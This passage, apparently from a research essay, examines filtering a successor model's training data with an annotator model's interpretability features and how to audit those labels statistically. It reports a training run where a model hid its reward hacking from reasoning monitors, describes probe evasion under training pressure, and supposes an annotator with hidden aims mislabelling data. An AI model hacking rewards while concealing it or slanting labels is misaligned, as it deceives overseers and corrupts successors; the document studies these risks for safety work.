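where $\theta$ stands for the successor's parameters and $L_\theta(z)$ for its loss on the example. The weights don't depend on $\theta$, so the successor can't improve its training loss by changing how it looks to the annotator's features. Training against the model's own probe adds a second term:

$$\nabla_\theta\left[L_\theta(z) + \lambda\,p(\mathbf{a}_\theta(z))\right]$$

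Here $p$ is the probe's score for the model's activations $\mathbf{a}_\theta(z)$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Training can reduce the penalty by removing the unwanted behaviour or by moving the activations to where the probe no longer responds, and the formula doesn't distinguish the two.

Reward shaping, which Bhalla and colleagues tried on preference data, falls between these methods. No gradient passes through the probe, but training reinforces any response that scores well, including one that scores well because the probe missed something. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model, as Goodfire does, keeps the probe's input from drifting during training, but the model can still learn to write responses that the frozen copy misreads.

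Repeated data filtering can create a weaker kind of selection pressure. Suppose every successor is flawed but has a 10% chance of passing an audit by luck. A developer who adjusts the filter and retrains after each failure has about a 65% chance of getting a pass within ten independent attempts. This selection happens between training runs instead of within one, but it still favours models that appear sound in the audit.

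An audit that reuses the filtering features has another weakness. The harmful text that survives the filter is the text on which those features didn't fire, so the successor learns about harm mainly from the material they detect worst, even though nothing has trained it to evade them.

### What happened when a penalty reached written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. In one small training run, Google mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in a task to earn a reward) to the reasoning as well, which put direct pressure on the signal that developers read. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

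During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. A developer who watched only the wording might have thought that hacking was declining. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks grew as fast as the signs of hacking did, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention them less.

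The analogy with features is limited, because a model can leave a sentence out of its reasoning and still do the same thing, whereas its activations are part of the computation that produces the answer. It may therefore be harder to change what a probe reads while keeping the behaviour. The penalty also applied to what the model wrote during its own training, which is much closer to reward shaping than to data filtering. The experiment was a single small run and was not part of any model that Google released.

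A closer parallel to the accident is filtering a model's own transcripts to train its successor. If developers remove transcripts that openly discuss hacking but keep those with silent hacks, the successor trains on examples of a model hacking without mentioning it. Freezing the annotator wouldn't prevent this, because the examples would be in the selected text.

### If the annotator can't be trusted

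An annotator could mislabel data deliberately as well as by mistake. Suppose it had acquired aims that its developers never intended, such as wanting later models to share its values. It could then give low marks to documents that worked against those aims, and each mark might look like an ordinary judgement call.

An annotator can have a large effect just by choosing among existing examples. Paulo and colleagues trained models on small selections from a dataset made up entirely of bad advice. Up to 60% of a model's answers were misaligned after training on one 5% selection, compared with only 20% after training on another of the same size. They chose the examples using estimates of each one's influence, and an annotator would need similar knowledge to do as much damage. But a reviewer who checked only whether each example was harmful would have seen little difference between the two selections.

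Reading features should make this kind of interference harder, because the annotator gives no answer that it could slant. To interfere, it would have to represent certain texts in a misleading way while still using those representations to predict the next word. A model trained against its own features might have learned to do something like this, which is a reason to prefer an annotator whose features played no part in its training.

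The method also relies on language models to describe the features and decide which are relevant. If the annotator or a closely related model does this work, it regains much of the influence that reading features took away. An annotator that writes synthetic training examples has even more influence, because subliminal learning can pass on traits that the text never mentions.

Features also can't correct for values that have shaped the annotator's representations. A model that had come to treat manipulation as ordinary persuasion might have no separate feature for manipulative text, even if it had no intention to deceive. Researchers could test these arguments by deliberately giving an annotator a hidden aim, then comparing its written judgements with its feature labels.

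### Do the labels suit a different successor?

Feature labels affect the successor only by determining which text it trains on, so the two models don't need to have the same features. Token labels do need some conversion if the models divide text into tokens differently, as Gemma, the annotator, and the successor models did in Rathi and Radford's work. When a token labelled as medical for Gemma covered only part of a successor's token, Rathi and Radford labelled the successor's whole token as medical.

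It is less certain that a text will affect two models in the same way. Paulo and colleagues tested this with three sets of about 6,000 examples of bad advice, one each on cars, careers and education. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on each set and counted the answers that another language model classified as misaligned. They repeated each filtering experiment 12 times with different random settings.

All of the examples in the careers data were harmful, but some did much more damage than others. On this data, about 45% of the model's answers were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the fifth with the highest influence scores lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the lowest raised it to almost 55%.

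Qwen and Llama models also became misaligned after training on these data, but the most damaging examples differed between models. The rank correlation between two models' influence scores was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for the advice on cars and sometimes negative for the other two datasets. Repeating the calculation for one model with a different random seed gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so random variation explains only part of the disagreement. Paulo and colleagues usually got worse results when they filtered OLMo's data with another model's scores than with OLMo's own. Models from the same family didn't clearly agree more than models from different families.

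Labels for an example's content may transfer between models better than these estimates of its effect, since the models broadly agreed about which examples were harmful. Paulo and colleagues also tested a mixture of good and bad advice. A harmfulness classifier separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 compared with 0.92 for the influence scores, but filtering with the influence scores worked at least as well as filtering with the classifier. A developer who wants to remove all bad advice can probably reuse another model's labels. If the developer can remove only the most damaging fifth, it would be better to estimate influence on the successor itself, or on an early version of it.

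Features seem to match across models to some extent. Li and colleagues report that Llama, Mistral and Qwen models share an interpretable feature space, which allows knowledge found in one family to be used in another. This is compatible with the disagreement over influence, because two models can both represent an example as overconfident career advice yet learn different amounts from it if they started with different knowledge and tendencies. Models that share concepts can also have different lists of features, since even SAEs trained on one model with different random seeds match only partly. A developer who changes annotators will therefore have to choose the features again.

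### Annotators weaker than the successor

At the frontier, the annotator will often be weaker than its successor, but its labels can still be useful. Rathi and Radford's small classifier could filter the data for a model about four times its size, because it only had to apply a distinction that Gemma and Claude had already drawn.

Paulo and colleagues' results for the Qwen 2.5 family suggest that an annotator's closeness to its successor may matter as much as its strength. Influence scores from the smallest model worked best on the 3-billion-parameter model, and scores from the 3-billion model worked best on the 7-billion one. Scores from the 14-billion model also worked best on the 7-billion one, but had only about half the effect of the 7-billion model's own scores. An annotator slightly weaker than its successor might therefore be more useful than a much stronger one, at least for estimating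 influence.

A weak annotator is most likely to fail on material it doesn't understand. It may recognise a paper as advanced chemistry without representing that one step solves a problem in making a weapon. Such errors are concentrated in the most difficult texts, from which a stronger successor might learn the most. Because the errors are systematic, a classifier trained on the labels would probably repeat them.

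The developer can still use a weak annotator to identify all documents on the subject and remove them. If 10,000 documents in a corpus dealt with advanced chemistry and 100 of them were dangerous, this would also remove 9,900 harmless ones. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how good the successor needs to be at chemistry.

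## What should be checked before the labels are used where errors are costly?

Before relying on feature labels where errors would have serious consequences, a developer should measure how much harmful material the labels miss and test how filtering with them changes a successor. A small random audit is not enough for either. The most convincing evidence comes from training small models with and without the filter, but checks that need less compute can expose a bad labeller first.

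### Why a small random audit isn't enough

Suppose a labeller has 90% recall on the million forum documents, 1,000 of which are harmful, and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 900 harmful documents and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 8% of its flags are correct. The other 100 harmful documents are among the 989,110 it doesn't flag.

Precision is easy to measure. Reading 1,000 flagged documents would show it to within about 2 percentage points. To look for misses, the developer has an expert read 3,000 random unflagged documents, and there is a 74% chance that none of them is harmful. That result sounds reassuring, but a clean sample of $n$ documents shows only, with 95% confidence, that the harmful share is below about $3/n$. Here the limit is 0.1%, or 989 documents, so recall could be as low as

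$$\frac{900}{900 + 989} \approx 48\%$$

Showing that recall is at least about 80% would take roughly 40,000 labels. A sample of that size would typically contain four of the missed documents, which would put the upper limit on total misses at about 226.

Lawyers face the same problem when they search company records for evidence. Some estimate elusion, the share of relevant documents among those nobody has reviewed. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes how the field became fixated on samples of 2,399 documents, which estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points. Two percent of the unflagged forum documents is nearly 20,000, about twenty times the number of harmful documents in the forum. The margin is narrower when relevant documents are rare, but finding no harmful documents in a sample of 2,399 would still be consistent with more than 1,200 misses.

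Grossman and Cormack (2021) warn in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* that samples of this size can expose a major failure but can't guarantee success. They also note that recall falls at each step of a multi-step search. If a keyword search finds 70% of the relevant documents, software finds 80% of those and reviewers recognise 75% of what remains, the final recall is 42%. A feature pipeline loses harmful documents in the same way if, for example, features pick out candidates and a language-model judge has to confirm them. The developer should therefore audit the data that will reach the successor.

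### Expert labels contain errors too

Grossman and Cormack estimate that an expert who read an entire collection would score only about 65% for both recall and precision when measured against a second expert's judgements. A majority vote of three experts might score about 75%.

Small error rates matter most among the unflagged documents because there are so many. If an expert wrongly calls one in a thousand harmless documents harmful, the estimate from a random audit of the forum data will include nearly 1,000 false misses in addition to the 100 real ones. A second expert should check every unflagged document that the first calls harmful. Experts can also overlook harm, so someone should reread a sample of the documents they judged harmless.

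The experts shouldn't know what the labeller decided. Grossman and Cormack compare reviewers who know or can guess the machine's answer to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner. Putting flagged and unflagged documents in one queue and hiding the feature descriptions avoids most of this problem.

### Sampling by score

Experts will find more of the missed documents if they concentrate on those the labeller nearly flagged. The developer can sort the unflagged documents into bands by score, sample some bands more heavily, and use the number of misses found in each sample to estimate the total in its band. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) shows the possible gain from dividing a sample into groups. To test a classifier that looked for paragraphs about wages, the researchers drew 60 paragraphs from each of ten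 groups. Over 1,000 repetitions, the spread of the recall estimates was 0.014, compared with 0.034 for random sampling.

In the forum example, suppose most of the missed documents have fairly high scores, and experts read 1,000 documents from each of three bands. The last column gives the 95% upper limit on misses in each band.

| Score band | Unflagged documents | Harmful documents missed | Likely number found | Upper limit on misses |
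|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 80 | 8 | 144 |
| Medium | 90,000 | 15 | 0 | 270 |
| Low | 889,110 | 5 | 0 | 2,667 |

The high band gives a useful estimate of how many more harmful documents a lower threshold would catch. But the low band could contain up to 2,667 misses, a looser limit than the one from 3,000 random documents, because fewer documents in that band were labeled. Any blind spot would also be in the low band, because documents on a subject that no chosen feature responds to will have low scores.

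Automatic methods for choosing what to label can have the same weakness. In *Low-Shot Validation*, Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021) estimated F1 scores for image classifiers when at most 0.1% of images were positive. Their method uses the labels collected so far to convert scores into probabilities, then picks the images whose labels should most improve the estimate. With as few as 100 labels, the estimate had a variance of 0.005, or a typical error of about 0.07. To save labels, the method considers only the highest-scoring images, which Poms and colleagues acknowledge can leave out too many of the classifier's misses.

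Estimates of how often rare events occur can be unreliable when a model helps choose which examples to label. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) labelled 2.5% of 142,404 credit card transactions to estimate the share that were fraudulent; 223 actually were. When a model helped choose the transactions, intervals that should have contained the true share 95% of the time did so only 63% to 82% of the time, depending on the method. With uniform random selection, they did so 92% of the time.

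The model had given 39 of the frauds a probability below 1%. Wu and colleagues suspect that samples without any of these produced estimates that were too low and too certain. Including some random choices didn't solve the problem, since all the model-guided methods already spread half of their selection probability evenly over the transactions.

### Correcting machine labels with a few true ones

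A developer can also use a small labelled sample to correct an estimate based on machine labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the labeller's average prediction and subtract its average error:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{x}_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f(x_i) - y_i\right]$$

Here $f$ is the machine label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and $y$ is the true label. The first sum covers $N$ documents with only machine labels, and the second covers $n$ random documents that also have expert labels. The estimate is right on average, however poor the labeller is. The labeller flags 1.089% of the forum data. In 3,000 random documents it would wrongly flag about 30 harmless ones and probably miss no harmful ones, so the correction would lower the estimated prevalence to about 0.1%.

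The 95% interval is

$$\hat{\theta} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{\sigma}^2_{f-y}}{n} + \frac{\hat{\sigma}^2_f}{N}}$$

where $\hat{\sigma}^2_{f-y}$ is the variance of the labeller's errors and $\hat{\sigma}^2_f$ is the variance of its labels. When the errors vary less than the true labels do, this interval is narrower than one based on the expert labels alone. In the forum data they vary more, because false alarms outnumber harmful documents by ten to one. The interval would be about ±0.36 percentage points, compared with ±0.11 if the developer ignored the labeller. Neither would be very reliable, since the sample would contain only about three harmful documents.

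*PPI++* (2023) fixes the first problem by giving the machine labels a weight, chosen from the data, that can fall to zero. In the forum example, the best weight would be about 0.08, and the interval would be only about 4% narrower than with expert labels alone.

A more precise labeller would help much more. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) expresses the error variance in terms of sensitivity and specificity:

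$$\sigma^2_{f-y} = (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity}) + \theta(1-\text{sensitivity}) - (\theta - p)^2$$

Here $\theta$ is the prevalence and $p$ is the share of documents flagged. If the labeller wrongly flagged one harmless document in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the interval would be less than half as wide as with expert labels alone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for calculating, before a study begins, how many true labels it needs.

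True labels also correct for shared errors, which can badly distort estimates based on agreement. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) simulated 500 items, 30% of them positive, with ten correlated machine judgements for each. Without true labels, a statistical model overestimated the prevalence by 21 percentage points in one setting and 30 in another. With true labels for 50 of the items, both prediction-powered inference and a version of the model that used the labels were off by no more than one point on average. Their intervals were still 14 to 43 points wide, so a lot of uncertainty remained.

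An accurate total can still hide a subject that the labeller misses completely. For that, the developer needs to test each subject separately.

### Planting known cases

A developer can measure recall by adding known harmful documents to a copy of the data and counting how many the pipeline flags, which avoids having to search for rare ones. If it flags 270 out of 300, its recall on documents of that kind is 90%, plus or minus about 3 percentage points.

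*Weak Supervision for Improved Precision in Search Systems* calculates that about 400 labelled examples are enough to estimate a rate to within 5 percentage points. Estimating recall that precisely would take about 400 harmful documents, and a random sample of the forum data would need about 400,000 documents to include that many. Planting known harmful documents in the data avoids having to search for them in such a large sample.

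The result applies only to the kinds of document the developer plants. People who haven't seen the chosen features should collect or write the planted documents, which might otherwise resemble the ones used to choose the features. The set should include paraphrases without technical terms, short passages inside long harmless documents, and requests with academic formatting, which caused errors in two classifiers in Anthropic's study of requests about biological weapons. Ten paraphrases of one document provide less evidence than ten separate documents, because the labeller will tend to catch or miss the paraphrases together. Harmless documents that resemble harmful ones, such as safety warnings, can show whether the filter removes too much.

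Other languages need their own test cases, since features chosen in English may not activate on the same concept in another language. Zhang and colleagues reused English labelling functions for other languages by first translating the text into English. A developer could also translate examples that the pipeline missed. If it flags the English translation but not the original, the miss is probably due to the language rather than the subject.

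Planted cases can't reveal a danger that nobody thought to plant.

### Adding a second labeller

A second labeller can find some of the unexpected misses if it uses different evidence, such as a text classifier trained on expert examples. The overlap between the two also gives an estimate of recall, by the same reasoning that ecologists use to count animals they have caught and released:

$$\text{recall of labeller 1} \approx \frac{\text{harmful documents that both flag}}{\text{harmful documents that labeller 2 flags}}$$

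This method overestimates recall when the two labellers tend to miss the same documents. Suppose the text classifier flags 700 of the 1,000 harmful documents. If the labellers' misses are unrelated, the feature labeller flags 630 of those 700, which gives the correct recall of 90%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.28, it flags about 668, and the estimate rises to 95.5%. The developer would then expect the feature labeller to have missed about 42 harmful documents, when it actually missed 100.

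*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses related population estimates to decide when reviewers can stop looking for relevant documents. In simulations, a cautious rule based on the estimate's 95% interval reached about the same recall as earlier methods with less reviewing. A developer could use such a rule to decide when to stop searching for harmful content that was missed, but would still need to consider what both labellers might miss.

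### Training small models with and without the filter

Even perfectly accurate labels might not have the intended effect on a successor. The direct test is to train several small models that differ only in their data: one on unfiltered data, one on data filtered by features, one on data filtered by a plain text classifier, and one on data with the same amount of text removed at random. The random removal shows how much of any change comes from losing data. Comparing the feature filter with the classifier shows whether the features add anything. They may not, because Rathi and Radford got nearly the same results with labels from a language model.

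All the filters should remove the same number of tokens, and the developer should repeat each run with different random seeds. In the image experiments by Friedrich and colleagues, changing the seed changed the share of unsafe outputs by at most 0.4 percentage points, while removing the flagged images changed it by about 4 points. The effect of filtering was therefore clear, but a half-point difference between two filters would not have been.

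Their experiments also suggest that a test on less data might predict the result of a larger run if the harmful share is the same. When 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, cutting the dataset from about eight million images to one million made no significant difference. Keeping the number of unsafe images fixed gave different results. The same 96,000 unsafe images made up 1.2% of a large training set and 9.6% of a smaller one, and the models trained on them produced 20.6% and 26.2% unsafe outputs, respectively. The pattern for a fixed share did not hold at 100,000 images, where 23.5% of outputs were unsafe, and nobody has shown that it holds for text.

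Results should be broken down by type of harm. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe images but accounted for only 0.8 points of the 4.1-point increase in unsafe outputs. Likewise, the number of missed documents on a subject may be a poor guide to how much those documents matter.

Small models may be unable to do anything dangerous whether or not their data is filtered, so a developer has to test filtering on a substitute subject such as medicine, or look for a trend across several model sizes. Maiwald and colleagues found that strict filtering of viral proteins became more effective as their models grew, and that it had the largest effect on predictions about viruses that infect humans. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how effective filtering would be for a frontier language model.

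If the developer plans to release the model's parameters, the comparison should also include an attempt to restore the missing knowledge through fine-tuning. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason for open release. The largest of those protein models recovered after about $80 of fine-tuning, so a low score beforehand is weak support for releasing the parameters.

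### Testing the successor without the features

The final successor needs tests that use none of the pipeline's features, because otherwise the result would be circular. Outside experts can write exam questions and try to get dangerous answers from the model. Features kept out of training can provide another check, but they may miss the same things the filter misses.

Automatic judges should be checked with similar care. Friedrich and colleagues labeled the training images with one classifier but scored the outputs with that classifier and three others, and required all four to rank the models in the same order. If a language-model judge helped choose the features, the developer should at least score the successor with a judge from a different model family.

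### When the annotator or dictionary changes

A new SAE can change which features fire even when their descriptions stay the same, so the developer has to repeat the checks. The developer can reuse the expert labels, which account for much of the expense, because they belong to documents and don't depend on the SAE. Poms and colleagues found that a validation set chosen for one model could also efficiently test other models trained for the same task. To reuse a sample that wasn't random, the developer must have recorded each document's chance of selection.

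The developer should compare the new labels with the old ones on known harmful documents, as well as over the whole corpus. If one document in a thousand is harmful, two labellers can agree on 99.9% of documents even when one of them misses every harmful one. The developer should also set aside some planted cases and not use them while adjusting the features, because repeatedly adjusting the features to pass the same test would eventually make that test too easy.

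If the new labels would remove noticeably different text, the developer should also repeat the training comparison, because the old result applies to the data that the old labels selected.

### Would the expert labels do more good in training?

Expert labels are scarce, so using them only for checks might waste them. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested five methods of learning from cheap, noisy labels on eight English datasets. Researchers had been using true labels to choose the methods' settings and decide when to stop training, even though the methods seemed to need no true labels for the training itself. Without true labels, the trained models did no better than the noisy labels.

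Zhu and colleagues then trained models directly on the true labels. For most sentence and document classification tasks, 10 to 20 labels per class were enough to match or beat one of the best methods for noisy labels. They also found that training on the noisy labels first and then on the true ones worked at least as well as more elaborate methods, so they recommend it as a baseline for testing new methods that need true labels. With 50 true labels per class, however, the noisy labels improved the result by less than one point on six of the eight datasets.

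Zhang and colleagues reproduced this result on older datasets but found that it depends on the task. On two of their more realistic tasks, a model trained only on true labels needed more than 1,000 of them to match one that also used noisy labels. On unfair contract terms, it never caught up, even with all the available labels. Google found in *Snorkel DryBell* (2018) that two content classifiers needed even more hand labels to match the noisy labels, about 12,000 for one and 80,000 for the other. Today's better pretrained models probably need fewer.

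Even ten true examples of a rare harm can take a lot of work to find. Finding ten harmful documents in the forum data by random search would mean reading about 10,000. Zhu and colleagues are probably right that a developer who has such examples should train on some of them, especially since a probe can work with about ten.

Their objection is weaker against a final audit. Documents used to train a labeller can't also test it fairly, and prediction-powered inference assumes that the labeller wasn't trained on the labelled sample. One solution is cross-fitting, which Wu and colleagues mention as an extension of the method. The developer divides the labels into several parts, trains the labeller on all but one, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this for each part.

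The audit can also improve the next version of the labeller. Zhu and colleagues found that training on true labels helped most when many of them contradicted the noisy labels, and helped substantially less once more than 70% agreed. An audit collects these contradictions, so the developer can train on them, but will then need fresh labels for the next audit.

### Matching the checks to the stakes

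How much checking is enough depends on what happens after a mistake. The requirements suggested here are judgements and don't come from an established standard.

If features only decide the order in which people review documents, a few hundred expert labels may be enough. Reviewers will notice the false alarms, and documents the features miss are no less likely to be found than without the ranking, as long as people still review a random share of the low-ranked ones. If nobody reads the low-ranked documents, the ranking is a filter and needs stricter checks.

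A developer removing hazardous knowledge should run all the checks described above, because a few missed documents could teach a model a dangerous step. The developer should set the lowest acceptable recall for each subject before seeing the results, then check that the lower end of the labeller's interval meets it. The training comparison should show that the feature filter reduces the dangerous skill more than random removal does, and at least as much as a text classifier does for the same loss of other abilities. If the filter does no better than the text classifier, the developer could use the classifier, which is simpler.

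Developers should also publish this evidence. Reflection's report on Beam gives precision and recall for a filter that removes badly transcribed pages, so publishing such figures is practical. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists deduplication and classification among the methods Anthropic used to clean and filter their training data. For a filter that supports a safety claim, outsiders would also need to know its error rates by subject and how the developer measured them.

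Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, as part of its case, that the company's training processes are somewhat unlikely to have produced unknown, pervasive misalignment. Data selection is part of training, so a developer who relied on feature labels would need to defend those labels to support a similar claim.

Using features to shape a model's values requires the most caution. Experts may disagree about which examples express a good value, so there may be no true labels to audit against. Even when they agree, it can be hard to tell from an example's content what a model will learn from it, as in Paulo and colleagues' experiments on bad advice.

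A developer who wants to use the labels to shape a model's values should give more weight to the training comparison than to label accuracy. The comparison should cover several kinds of behaviour that played no part in selecting the data, and people should read samples of both what the filter removed and what it kept. If the filter does no better than random removal, or the results change substantially with a different annotator, the developer shouldn't use the labels for this purpose, however accurate they appear.
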